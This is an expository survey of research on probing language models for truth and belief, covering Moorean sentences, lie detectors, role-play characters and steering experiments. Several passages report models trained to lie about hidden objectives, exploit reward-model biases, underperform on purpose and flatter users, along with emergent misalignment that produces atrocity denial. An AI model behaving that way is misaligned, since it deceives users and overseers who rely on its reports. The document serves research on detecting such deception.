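The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though both halves can be true at once. In KD45, no agent can believe such a sentence. An agent that believes "φ, and I don't believe φ" believes φ, so by positive introspection it believes that it believes φ. It also believes that it doesn't believe φ, which violates consistency. The weaker version of Stalnaker's logic shows that such beliefs can remain impossible even if positive introspection fails.

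Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models on sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", which they built from 200 propositions. They attributed the sentences to a speaker called Robin and asked whether what Robin said made sense. Overall, the models accepted these sentences less often than ordinary ones and more often than outright contradictions, as people do.

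They then changed the situation so that Robin read the first half aloud from a worksheet and added a comment. This removes the absurdity, because reading a sentence aloud doesn't commit anyone to it. Acceptance rose by 53 percentage points when the models reasoned before answering and by 40 when they didn't. For ordinary sentences it rose by only 6 and 15 points respectively, so the models were responding to more than the classroom setting.

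But the models didn't seem to reach these judgements by working out what Robin believed. Zheng and colleagues asked them what Robin would say in each of 12 situations, and separately which situations Robin might be in after saying the Moorean sentence. The answers often didn't match. If Robin had evidence that the gate was closed but believed it was open, most models answered that Robin would say it was open. Yet many of them also answered that Robin could have said the Moorean sentence in that situation. Reasoning made these mismatches more common, and some models mentioned Moore by name in over 89% of their reasoning traces. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences.

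The study tests beliefs about Robin's beliefs, so it doesn't show whether the models' own beliefs obey the ban. A probe could test this, and the result would help show whether the probe tracks belief or truth. Suppose the mayor lost an election held after the model's training data ends. "The mayor lost the election, and I don't believe that the mayor lost" is then true of the model. A probe that tracked truth perfectly would accept this sentence, while a probe that tracked a coherent set of beliefs would reject it.

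### Asking the model whether it lied

A lie detector can use a model's self-report without trusting it. Cooney and colleagues built one called Did-You-Lie. After the model answers a question, they ask, "Did you lie in the last message?", and a probe reads the activations at the model's "yes" or "no".

For training data, they asked models which country a famous city is in. They told the models to answer honestly, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. They kept only questions that a model got right under neutral conditions, and discarded cases where an honest model falsely confessed. In the remaining data, a confession ("yes") always follows a lie, but a denial ("no") can follow either a lie or an honest answer. To do well, the probe has to use the activations to tell false denials from true ones.

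Three methods did much worse on the 13 models trained to lie than on models prompted to lie. Did-You-Lie did best of the three on the trained models, with a median balanced accuracy of 0.65. The other two, an ordinary deception probe and a classifier that uses answers to unrelated questions, were close to chance. The trained models' hidden behaviours included inventing citations in answers about AI safety and praising the work of anyone who seemed to be an Anthropic researcher.

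These figures depend on whether the models really held the beliefs they denied. The models stated these beliefs in their written reasoning, but a model can learn to write such reasoning without relying on it. Cooney and colleagues therefore tested some of the models on new tasks where the belief would matter but which didn't ask about it. Models trained to assume a particular gender did so in 60% of cases for one base model and 78% for the other. Those trained to do badly at mathematics in English reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems, including ones disguised as interview puzzles. This is good evidence that these models held the beliefs, but the team doesn't report the same check for the models with the other hidden behaviours.

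The lower accuracy seems to come from the training rather than the subject matter. When Cooney and colleagues put the instructions about the user's gender in an ordinary model's prompt, the probe's balanced accuracy was 0.85. Fine-tuning may have made the denial so automatic that the activations no longer mark it as a lie, or it may have moved the signal somewhere the probe doesn't read. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) later reported success with probes in this hidden-goal setting.

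Cooney and colleagues also found that the self-reports can be unreliable on their own. Llama 3.3 70B, with no special training, wrongly confessed on 4 of 22 questions, including one about whether it had a hidden objective. A version trained to exploit the biases of reward models (the systems that score answers during training) answered yes when asked if it had a "hidden objective" but no when asked if it had a "secret objective", and denied having been trained to exploit those biases. On questions about four other hidden behaviours that it didn't have, the ordinary Llama model falsely confessed 17.5% to 20% of the time, while two newer Qwen models did so at most 2.5% of the time.

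### Whether a belief probe should require introspection

A probe for belief shouldn't require introspection, because much of its value lies in finding beliefs that the model can't or won't report. People can have such beliefs too. Someone may sincerely deny thinking a colleague is careless, yet check everything that colleague writes. If we made introspection part of the definition, we would have to say this person doesn't hold the belief, and that a model with poor self-knowledge has few beliefs.

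Introspection is still worth testing separately. If a model's reports of the form "I believe φ" agree with the probe's scores for φ, except near the cut-off, the reports are useful additional evidence. If they disagree, the researcher needs other evidence to tell whether the probe or the model is wrong. Rejecting Moorean sentences is a more modest requirement, and a reasonable one for any probe meant to handle sentences about the model's own beliefs.

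Introspection matters when the question is what a model believes about itself. To show that a model doesn't believe it has some goal, an auditor needs a probe that works on sentences such as "I have this goal". But even a perfect probe for that belief wouldn't show that the goal is absent. Cooney and colleagues think it is probably possible to train a model that has a harmful goal but isn't aware enough of it to report it honestly. For such a model, the probe would correctly give "I have this goal" a low score, and the auditor would have to look for the goal in the model's behavior.

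## Whose belief a probe reads when the model plays a role

An auditor who scores the sentence "I have this goal" needs to know whose belief the score describes. A language model can answer as its usual assistant character or, if a user asks, as a medieval physician, and the two disagree about many things. So far, □φ has meant "the agent believes φ", which cannot express such disagreements. Logicians who study several agents at once label the operator with the agent's name.

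### One operator for each believer

Suppose a novelist asks a model to answer as a medieval physician and pastes in a page from an old medical manual that recommends bleeding as a treatment for fever. Let φ be "Bleeding cures a fever." At least four agents in this conversation could have a view on φ.

| Agent | View | Formula | Worlds that stay open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The default assistant | φ is false | Bₐ¬φ | Only worlds where bleeding fails |
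| The physician the model is playing | φ is true | Bₚφ | Only worlds where bleeding works |
| The user | Undecided | ¬Bᵤφ and ¬Bᵤ¬φ | Some of each |
| The author of the manual | φ is true | Bₜφ | Only worlds where bleeding works |

Consistency (axiom D) applies to each agent separately. It forbids Bₚφ together with Bₚ¬φ, but allows Bₚφ together with Bₐ¬φ. Every agent in the table is therefore consistent. If we drop the subscripts, the physician's view and the assistant's become □φ and □¬φ, which look like the contradictory beliefs of a single agent.

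The assistant can also have beliefs about the physician. BₐBₚφ means that the assistant believes that the physician believes φ, and this can be true even if the assistant believes φ is false (Bₐ¬φ). So a probe that finds the physician's opinion in a model's activations may have found only the assistant's belief about that opinion, not a second believer.

Subscripts make it easy to explain away bad results, because a researcher can attribute any contradictory scores to different agents. The consistency test is meaningful only if the researcher says in advance which agent a prompt is supposed to bring out.

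Activations can contain more than one of these opinions at once. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Wentao Zhu and colleagues on short stories whose main character may be mistaken. Linear probes accurately decoded both what the character believed and what was true in the story.

### How earlier sentences change a score

Schouten and colleagues measured how much a probe's score for a sentence depends on the sentences before it. They used models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 or 13 billion parameters. In one dataset, the model reads a school science question, such as whether New York's shortest day falls in December or June, and then a proposed answer. They scored the answer once alone and once after relevant facts such as "December is during the winter for New York."

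One logistic regression probe on the smaller Llama 2 model gave answers an average score of 0.50 when no facts came before them. The average rose to 0.78 for answers that the facts supported and fell to 0.24 for answers that the facts contradicted.

The team then changed the text to say that the same facts were incorrect. If the model relies on its own prior judgment of the facts, a supported answer should still score 0.78. If it relies on the text, the score should return to 0.50 or fall below it. The average score was 0.59, closer to Bₜ than to Bₐ in the table, so the probe followed the text more than any prior judgment of the model's. In the later layers of another model, OLMo-7B, the instruction-tuned version followed the text more often than the version without instruction tuning.

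Some of the change in the probe's score was unrelated to anyone's opinion. Replacing the facts with random characters changed the score about as much as the real facts had, and unrelated facts had nearly as large an effect. Training the probe on examples that included relevant facts roughly halved the effect of random characters and reduced the effect of unrelated facts by about a third. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that relevant text usually changes truth representations more than random text does, although it makes this comparison only at the final layer. A researcher who sees a score change during a conversation should therefore first check how much an irrelevant conversation of the same length would change it.

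### Conversations that reverse the scores

Long conversations can reverse a probe's verdicts on some topics and leave others alone. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, showed this mainly on Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes-or-no questions, scored both "Yes" and "No" as answers, and calculated a margin:

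margin = sum over all questions of (score of the true answer − score of the false answer)

These scores are the probe's totals before it maps them to the range from 0 to 1. If the true answer to a question scores 2 and the false one scores −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If a conversation changes the scores to −1 and 1, the question adds −2, because the probe now scores the false answer higher.

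Their first probe's outputs reversed after a short prompt that announced today was "opposite day" and gave two examples of wrong answers. The probe may have detected which answer the model was supposed to give. They therefore trained a second probe on questions with and without that prompt, and in both cases labelled the answers by whether they were factually correct.

They then replayed two conversations to the model. In one, an AI system discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The new probe's margin on general science questions stayed positive throughout, but its margin on questions about the conversation's topic turned negative. The model's answers changed in the same way. After the chakra conversation, its accuracy fell from 78% to 0% on questions about chakras, but only from 99% to 95% on general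 ones. The chakra result is more convincing, because nobody knows for certain the correct answer to questions like "Do you experience qualia?"

Several further tests suggest that the model's role matters more than the subject of the text:

- When the conversation was an argument between two AI systems about whether they were conscious, the margin went back and forth as the model took each side.
- A science-fiction story about a civilization inside the sun barely changed the margin on questions about its subject.
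- When the researchers added an exchange in which the model criticized its earlier answers about chakras, the margin partly recovered.

Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model was playing a role and that its underlying knowledge had not changed. If so, their probe may have been reading Bₚ all along. With no conversation before the question, the assistant is the only character, so Bₐ and Bₚ are the same. The opposite-day examples don't distinguish the two either, since someone who plays that game says false things without believing them. The probe's readings on the general questions would not change, because a mystic and an assistant agree that sound can't travel through a vacuum.

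The team tested few conversations and noted that asking a question may itself change the model's role. They found the effect in a 12-billion-parameter model but hardly at all in a 4-billion-parameter one, so it may be stronger in larger models.

### Fifteen characters from the past

Researchers can use historical characters to separate truth from a character's opinion, because we know roughly what people of the time believed. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play 15 characters. Ten were real people, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five were generic figures, such as a 1930s radio engineer.

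For each character, they generated 120 false statements that people of the era believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, and 120 false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. A probe that tracks truth should score both sets low, while one that tracks the character's beliefs should score only the first set high.

They brought out the characters in four ways:

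- A prompt described the character's identity, era, manner of speaking and limits of knowledge.
- Up to 32 questions and answers gave facts about the character's life without naming the character.
- Fine-tuning trained the model on 300 answers in character.
- Open Character Training used a short written description of the character's voice and worldview. It trained the model to prefer answers that fit the description, then trained it on the character's reflections about itself.

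For comparison, they included emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad answers makes it malicious in general. The bad answers here were harmful medical advice.

The role-play worked. Prompted models always gave their identity in character, and fine-tuned ones did so 98% of the time. Answers about the biographical facts were less reliable, reaching 50% with all 32 facts.

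To compare the trained models, the researchers rescaled each probe so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. The lift is how far training moved a set of false statements up this scale. They also adapted two tests of belief depth from Slocum and colleagues. One checks whether a model stands by a false claim when challenged ("Are you sure? Many experts disagree"), and the other checks whether it reasons from the claim in a later answer. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

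| Training | Lift | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The first two rows are about beliefs from the character's era. The lift in the last row is for statements that deny historical atrocities or praise those responsible, and the two percentages cover false statements on 13 subjects. The rows therefore compare kinds of training using different falsehoods.

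Fine-tuning changed the model's outputs much more than it changed the probe's scores. After fine-tuning, the era's false beliefs averaged 0.43 on the rescaled probe, while statements that are true now and were accepted then averaged 0.86. The model maintained 65% of those true statements but only 14% of the false beliefs, and it often retracted a false belief while staying in character. A model that had fully adopted Darwin's outlook would have treated both kinds of statement alike.

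On one layer, prompting lowered the average raw score by 0.91 for the era's false beliefs, by 1.61 for truths that the era accepted, and by 1.88 for falsehoods that the character would have rejected. The character's opinion thus affected the truth scores, but it did not make the era's false beliefs look true. Prompted models were also less likely than fine-tuned ones to stand by those beliefs.

The character's opinion showed up more clearly in a different direction. A linear probe trained to separate the two sets of false statements was right 95% of the time, and its direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction. This suggests that researchers could build separate probes for truth and for what a character would accept. But the second probe might also respond to how plausible or old-fashioned a statement sounds, so it would need testing on characters from the same period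 who disagreed.

Emergent misalignment changed the model more deeply, but the 56% overstates the change in belief. The misaligned models stood by false claims of every kind, including harmless ones such as the wrong capital of a country, for which the lift was only 0.01. Some of their persistence must therefore reflect a general tendency not to back down rather than belief. The evidence for a change in belief is stronger for atrocity denial, where the lift was 0.29 with a probe trained on the misaligned model and 0.48 with the original model's probe.

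The lift from Open Character Training depends more on the choice of probe. On a late layer, training raised scores for the era's beliefs above those for the matched falsehoods by 0.20 with new probes and by 0.04 with the original probe. Sturgeon and colleagues attribute most of this difference to calibration. They also found that the trained models denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model, which supports a real change in outlook.

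It is harder to tell whose outlook changed. The misaligned model had no historical character to play, so a higher score there suggests a change in Bₐ, the assistant's own beliefs. The models from Open Character Training still had the character's prompt when the researchers tested them, so a higher score could reflect either a change in the assistant or a more thorough performance of the character. Testing the same models without the prompt would help to distinguish these.

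The weak effect of prompting seems to conflict with the reversals that Lampinen and colleagues found. Lampinen and colleagues scored the model's answers, while Sturgeon and colleagues put statements in the user's message. This difference may not explain the conflict, because Sturgeon and colleagues report similar results with the statements in the model's message. The length of the conversation may matter more. A system prompt describes a character once, while the chakra conversation shows the model speaking in character for several turns.

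### Testing probes against the default assistant's beliefs

Another approach is to choose whose beliefs matter first, then test which probes track them. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) chose the default assistant. They define a default belief as a stance that the assistant character consistently expresses when it has no incentive to lie. To identify these beliefs, they asked each question five times with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts the default belief, even if the character the model is playing would believe it, because a false claim can harm a user whether the model is deceiving or playing a role.

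The definition lets researchers establish Bₐφ without a probe, but it assumes that the assistant answers honestly. Cooney and colleagues trained models to deny beliefs in their ordinary answers, and if such a model repeated a denial five times, the denial would look like a default belief. Von Klinski and colleagues also discarded every question that the assistant got wrong, so default belief always matches the truth in their data.

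The experiment used prompts for 15 characters who reject basic facts. Five come from the real world, such as a flat-earther, five from fiction, such as a Party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and five from history, such as a Ptolemaic astronomer. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered 1,486 questions twice, once as the assistant and once in character, which gave 8,916 responses.

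If each answer keeps its own prompt, every false answer follows a character's prompt and every true one follows the assistant's, so a probe can succeed by detecting which prompt was used. The shared-persona test removes this clue by putting both answers after the character's prompt. The probe then has to rank "the Moon landing was real" above "the government faked it" while the model is playing a conspiracy theorist.

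The true answer in this test is also the less likely one, goes against the character's beliefs, and disobeys the prompt. Three further tests separate these possible confounds:

- **Likelihood.** The model plays a game that awards points for wrong answers. After many rounds, it gives the wrong answer a higher probability than the right one.
- **Persona belief.** The prompt introduces Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, and adds that the reply may agree or disagree with Nora.
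- **Compliance.** The prompt requires an answer in square brackets. The probe has to rank a correct answer in round brackets above a wrong one in square brackets.

The table gives the AUROC of several probes on Llama 3.3 70B. A high value means the probe ranks answers matching the default belief above the others.

| Probe's training data | Own prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
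|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as chat answers | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" (Did-You-Lie) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to the same prompts (DolusChat) | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
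| The team's own | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The earlier probes did worst on the compliance test. Eight of the nine scored below 0.4 on it, and the ninth did badly on other tests. Chat models learn to be both truthful and obedient, so a probe meant to detect truthfulness can easily detect obedience instead if its training data doesn't separate the two.

The team's own probe is an ordinary logistic regression that reads the token marking the end of the answer. The team trained it on plain and negated facts in chat form, and on questions whose prompts tell the model to give a wrong answer. For example, when the prompt says to answer "No" to everything and the question is whether oxygen has the symbol O, "Yes" is still labeled correct.

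Von Klinski and colleagues built this training data to remove the three confounds, so they don't find the perfect scores on the confound tests surprising. The score of 0.976 on the shared-persona test is better evidence, since the training data contained no characters. Most of the improvement came from adding the forced wrong answers, since a nearly identical probe trained without them scored 0.885.

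On Gemma 3, however, DolusChat did slightly better than the team's probe on the shared-persona test, with 0.934 against 0.900. Fictional characters were the hardest. For a wizard from the Harry Potter books, the probe's AUROC on Gemma 3 was only 0.693. The team suggests that training text describes fictional worlds in such detail that facts about them become entangled with facts about the real world.

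On Gemma 4, Did-You-Lie scored 1.000 with each answer's own prompt and at least 0.99 on all three confound tests, but 0.171 on the shared-persona test. The team infers that other confounds remain. The probe may also have scored low because it detects lies by the character rather than by the assistant. A conspiracy theorist who says that the Moon landing was real is lying, and a probe that reads the reply to "Did you lie?" might register this. Each pair in the test contains one answer that the character believes and one that the character rejects, so if we label the answers by the character's beliefs, the AUROC becomes 1 − 0.171 = 0.829.

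Nobody has shown that the team's probe still works in a long conversation. The study used single questions, and results from Lampinen and colleagues give some reason for concern. Their probe was also trained on prompts that demanded wrong answers, on the same Gemma 3 model, and its outputs still reversed after the conversation about chakras.

### The objection that role-play leaves no single believer

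All of these experiments treat the assistant as something that can have beliefs. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argues that it makes little sense to ascribe beliefs literally to a language model or to the characters it plays.

A language model estimates how a text is likely to continue. If the text so far describes a helpful assistant, the likely continuation is what such an assistant would say. The text always fits many possible characters, and each new sentence rules some out, but the model never has to choose one.

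"Role play with large language models" compares this to a game of twenty questions in which the model is supposed to think of an object. A person would pick an object and stick to it. If we ask a model to reveal its object and then regenerate the reply several times, it may name different objects, all consistent with its earlier answers, because it had not picked one.

If characters work in the same way, a probe's score might not match any character's belief. Suppose that, given the text so far, the speaker is a sincere flat-earther with probability 0.8 and a comedian imitating one with probability 0.2. A probe that averaged their beliefs using these probabilities would give "The Earth is flat" a score of 0.8, although the flat-earther is certain it is true and the comedian is certain it is false.

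Shanahan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of false answer by how a model behaves. If the model is making something up, its answer varies when we regenerate it. If it is playing an honest character with outdated information, the answer stays much the same. If it is playing a deceiver, the answer depends on what the listener knows. For example, a model playing a dishonest car dealer lies about the car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age. A lie detector could use these differences without assuming that the model or its character literally believes anything.

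The argument is strongest for models trained only to predict text, which are the models Shanahan and colleagues discuss. They say it is unclear how far the argument applies after further training. That training makes one character, the assistant, much more likely than the rest, and the results on historical characters suggest that the model mostly keeps the assistant's view of the facts when a prompt asks it to play someone else. Even if the assistant is just the role the model has been trained on most, a role that gives the same answers every time is stable enough to define Bₐ, whether or not it amounts to literal belief. On Imperial College London's *Large Language Models* page, Shanahan also allows that future changes could gradually make it legitimate to ascribe beliefs to these systems more literally.

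The objection holds only for how results are reported. Researchers can test the claim that the assistant character treats φ as true. Reporting instead that "the model believes φ" suggests that one of the characters is the model's real self, which none of the experiments shows.

### Which believer suits which purpose

For many lies, the choice between the assistant's beliefs and the active character's makes no difference. The car dealer has different aims from the assistant but the same information about the car, so Bₐ and Bₚ agree, and a detector based on either should flag the lie. The results differ only when the character's beliefs differ from the assistant's, as the flat-earther's do.

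The default assistant's belief is the better target for monitoring false claims that reach users. It also suits audits of whether a model is withholding something it would normally say. However, it causes false alarms about fiction. A novelist who asked the model to play a medieval physician has not been deceived by the physician's advice, so the monitor must also take the user's request into account. And because training can change the assistant, this target misses errors the assistant has come to accept. If emergent misalignment led the assistant to deny an atrocity consistently, the denial would count as honest, and only a fact checker would catch it.

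The active character's belief is more useful for predicting what a model will do next. A model that has played a mystic for an hour will probably give advice that fits the mystic's beliefs, whatever the assistant would have said at the start. This target also suits detecting lies told within a role, as when a flat-earther tells an employer that the Earth is round. Training such a probe requires labels for what each character believes, and examples like Nora's, in which the character's belief differs from what the prompt asks the model to say.

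The view that there is no single believer suits work on models without assistant training and questions about whether language models have minds. It leaves an auditor with no believer to hold responsible for an answer, but it is a good reason to score the same sentence in several contexts as a precaution. A low score for "I have this goal" under the assistant's usual prompt is evidence about the assistant, but much weaker evidence about a character the model might play fifty messages later.

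## Whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe could reliably indicate how the default assistant regards a sentence even if what it reads has no effect on what the model does. The standard axioms don't rule this out, because they relate an agent's beliefs to each other, to the facts and to its beliefs about itself, but not to its actions. Yet we attribute beliefs to people largely to explain what they do. For example, we explain why Ana took an umbrella by saying that she thinks it will rain.

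A model can hold information that it never uses. Suppose its activations have two numbers, h₁ and h₂, which are both 1 when a statement is true and −1 when it is false, and the later layers answer "true" whenever 3h₁ + 0h₂ is positive. A probe that reads only h₂ has an AUROC of 1, but changing h₂ never changes the answer because the later layers multiply it by zero. The probe's score depends only on the activation, so it doesn't show whether the later layers use h₂.

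### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein list use as one of their four criteria for calling a representation belief-like. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

| Criterion | What it requires | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The decoded beliefs are mostly true on topics where the model should have true beliefs | True beliefs should help explain why the model performs well |
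| Coherence | The beliefs are consistent, survive rephrasing, and extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author" | Otherwise it is unclear what the model believes |
| Uniformity | The same way of decoding works across subjects | Researchers can then read beliefs on subjects where they don't know the answer |
| Use | The model uses the representation as a belief when it determines its output | Beliefs guide action |

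Herrmann and Levinstein apply accuracy only where researchers know the facts and have good reason to think the model does too, so it doesn't require every belief to be true. They compare this to interpreting someone who speaks an unknown language. We would start by assuming that the speaker is right about whether it is raining, not about monetary policy. Once we understood the language, we could discover the speaker's false beliefs. Similarly, a researcher could use easy facts to find a representation, then discover that it marks the guidebook's claim about the bridge as true.

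They grant that requiring reasonable beliefs instead of accurate ones might be more appealing philosophically. A researcher controls the training data and could fill it with misleading evidence, like the deceiving demon in Descartes. A model could then reason well and still have very inaccurate beliefs. They prefer accuracy because reasonableness is difficult to test for, and because true beliefs lead to success while merely reasonable ones need not. They allow that reasonableness may suit models trained on specially curated or synthetic text.

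In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) proposed three related criteria for deciding whether a probe has found a representation of a linguistic property, such as whether a noun is singular or plural.

- Information: the activations carry information about whether the noun is plural.
- Use: the model relies on those activations in the right way. If a researcher edits the activation for "People" from plural to singular, the model should predict "is" next instead of "are".
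- Misrepresentation: the activations could in principle be wrong, for instance by marking a plural noun as singular.

Information corresponds to accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein consider misrepresentation redundant for their purposes, because anything that represents truth could assign a sentence the wrong truth value.

Testing whether a model uses a representation is harder for belief than for grammar, because what the model does with a belief also depends on its aims. A truthful model and a deceptive one would both benefit from more accurate beliefs but would give different answers. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore suggest tests in which the aim is clear. A prompt might describe someone who wants to stay dry in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If a researcher pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and the model then recommends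 the newspaper instead of the umbrella, that is evidence that the model uses what the probe reads.

### Belief without an inner representation

Some philosophers think that belief requires no particular inner representation. *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) defends a dispositional account, on which believing something is having a certain pattern of tendencies. Someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous tends to call them hideous if asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted on seeing them, and think less of a friend's taste for buying a pair. Neural states are not part of the pattern, so an alien with the same tendencies and a completely different brain would have the same belief.

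Schwitzgebel argues that this captures why we care about beliefs. We want to know what people will do, feel and conclude, and their internal architecture matters only insofar as it supports those tendencies. Because the tendencies include conscious experiences, Schwitzgebel also defines a version of belief that leaves those experiences out and could apply to language models. Under this definition, a model that believes a claim should output it consistently when asked and frequently when it is relevant to something else the model is writing.

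Lying is compatible with this account, because tendencies hold only when nothing interferes. Someone who hates plaid dungarees might not say so to a friend who is proud of a new pair. The models trained to assume that the user is a woman are a harder case, because they denied the assumption when asked but often relied on it elsewhere. Schwitzgebel treats such mixed patterns as in-between cases of belief. An auditor would learn more from a list of situations where the model acts on the assumption than from a verdict on whether the model believes it.

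*Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* defines the rival view, representationalism, as the claim that believing something means having an inner representation of it that shapes one's thinking in the right way. Schwitzgebel objects that this assumes too much about how minds are built. *Against dispositionalism* defends a representational theory in which the generalizations about how beliefs form, persist and change determine which relation to a representation counts as belief.

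Truth probes fit representationalism better, because they are meant to detect an inner state. On a dispositional account, the probe's score can only be evidence about the tendencies that make up the belief, and a probe that detects nothing doesn't show that the model has no belief. But the unused number h₂ is not a belief on either account, because it has no causal role and doesn't contribute to any tendency.

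In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes a "thought logging" system that would record an AI's most important attitudes as they change, which is more ambitious than finding beliefs one at a time. In a chess game, the log might contain the goal of winning, a judgment with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

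Such a log would have to record attitudes as well as contents. A model could represent "The shop is shut" because it believes this, wants it to be true, or has been prompted to suppose it. A truth probe doesn't distinguish belief from supposition unless it is trained on data that separates the two. This may explain why probes classify false claims as true when a prompt tells the model to assume them.

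Chalmers also separates active beliefs from inactive ones, such as your belief, while asleep, that Paris is the capital of France. He suggests that a neural network's activations hold active judgments and its weights hold inactive beliefs. On this view, a probe, which reads activations, detects an active judgment.

According to Chalmers, theories of what an inner state represents rely mainly on two kinds of principle. Information principles concern what causes the state or correlates with it, and use principles concern its effects. Neither kind seems to be enough alone, so theories increasingly combine them. An ordinary probe result shows only that the state correlates with something, so a researcher has to change the state to test whether the model uses it.

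### Steering and ablation

Suppose d is a truth direction of length 1. There are two common ways to intervene on it while a model processes a prompt.

- Steering moves the activation along the direction: h′ = h + αd, where α sets the size and sign of the push.
- Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction: h′ = h − (h·d)d.

If h = (2, 1) and d = (1, 0), steering with α = −4 gives (−2, 1), which a probe along d would read as false instead of true. Ablation gives (0, 1), which carries no information along d. The researcher then runs the remaining layers and compares the output with the original.

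Chalmers describes a clear success with the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the game, then trained probes to read the color of the piece on each square from the network's activations. When they edited the activations so that a black piece read as white, the network made moves more appropriate to a white piece on that square, so it was using what the probe had read.

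A change in a model's answer can be weaker evidence that the model uses what the probe reads. If the prompt asks whether a statement is true, steering might just make the word "True" more likely. A very large push along any direction can also disrupt the model, so researchers need to compare the result with pushes of the same size in random directions. A failed intervention doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the information, because there may be a second copy elsewhere in the model.

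The umbrella test avoids the first problem because it checks for consequences of the belief. Work by Meng and colleagues, which Chalmers also discusses, shows why it matters to check a range of consequences. They edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Chalmers concludes that the method doesn't appear to reveal a robust representation of the proposition.

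### A general truth direction that doesn't steer

A representation that met both the uniformity and use criteria would be the best candidate for belief. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports truth directions that seem to meet one or the other.

They collected true and false statements of five types:

| Type | Example of a true statement |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
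| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | I told the jury the correct information |

The ethical statements describe actions, and "true" there means that most people would consider the action right. Each of the other types had about 1,200 statements.

They also built two datasets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they asked a model a science or mathematics question, then asked it again on behalf of a user who claimed relevant expertise and preferred a different answer from the model's. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted this as a lie. The control cases used the same question and user profile, but the user preferred a different answer and the model kept its original one.

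In the other dataset, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so the user expects false statements. Ying and colleagues count true statements here as lies because those statements violate that expectation.

On Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of data it was trained on. Probes trained on any one of the five types also worked well on the other four and on some existing deception tests, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lies had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five types.

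A probe trained on all the data together did well on every dataset, about as well as the best individual probes, so the failures do not show that the model lacks a general direction. Probes trained on one type of data may have picked up a mixture of general and specific directions that didn't transfer.

It is less clear that this general direction represents truth, or what the model believes. A probe that tracked truth perfectly would have an AUROC of 0 on the expectation-inverted data, because the labels there count true statements as lies. A probe that does well on every dataset must be tracking something closer to whether a statement is appropriate in its context. The sycophancy labels are also questionable, because a model that changes its answer after hearing from someone with a PhD in mathematics may have been persuaded rather than be flattering the user, in which case the new answer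 isn't a lie.

Ying and colleagues found that they could predict transfer from the angle between two probes' directions, but only if they allowed for how much the activations vary along each dimension. Their measure is

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

where a and b are the probes' weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much they vary and how they vary together. Suppose a = (1, 3) and b = (1, −3), and the two coordinates vary independently with variances of 100 and 0.01. The ordinary cosine similarity is −0.8, so the probes seem almost opposed. The adjusted similarity is 99.91 / 100.09, or about 0.998. The probes rank statements almost identically, because the coordinate on which they disagree hardly varies.

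The adjusted measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. A cosine similarity near 0 is therefore weak evidence by itself that two probes read different things. This applies to the near-0 similarity between truth directions found with and without a question in the prompt.

Part of the probes' difficulty in detecting sycophantic lying seems to come from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Probes trained on the four types other than ethical had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of both the 70-billion- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, though it could also be a by-product of whatever causes the sycophancy.

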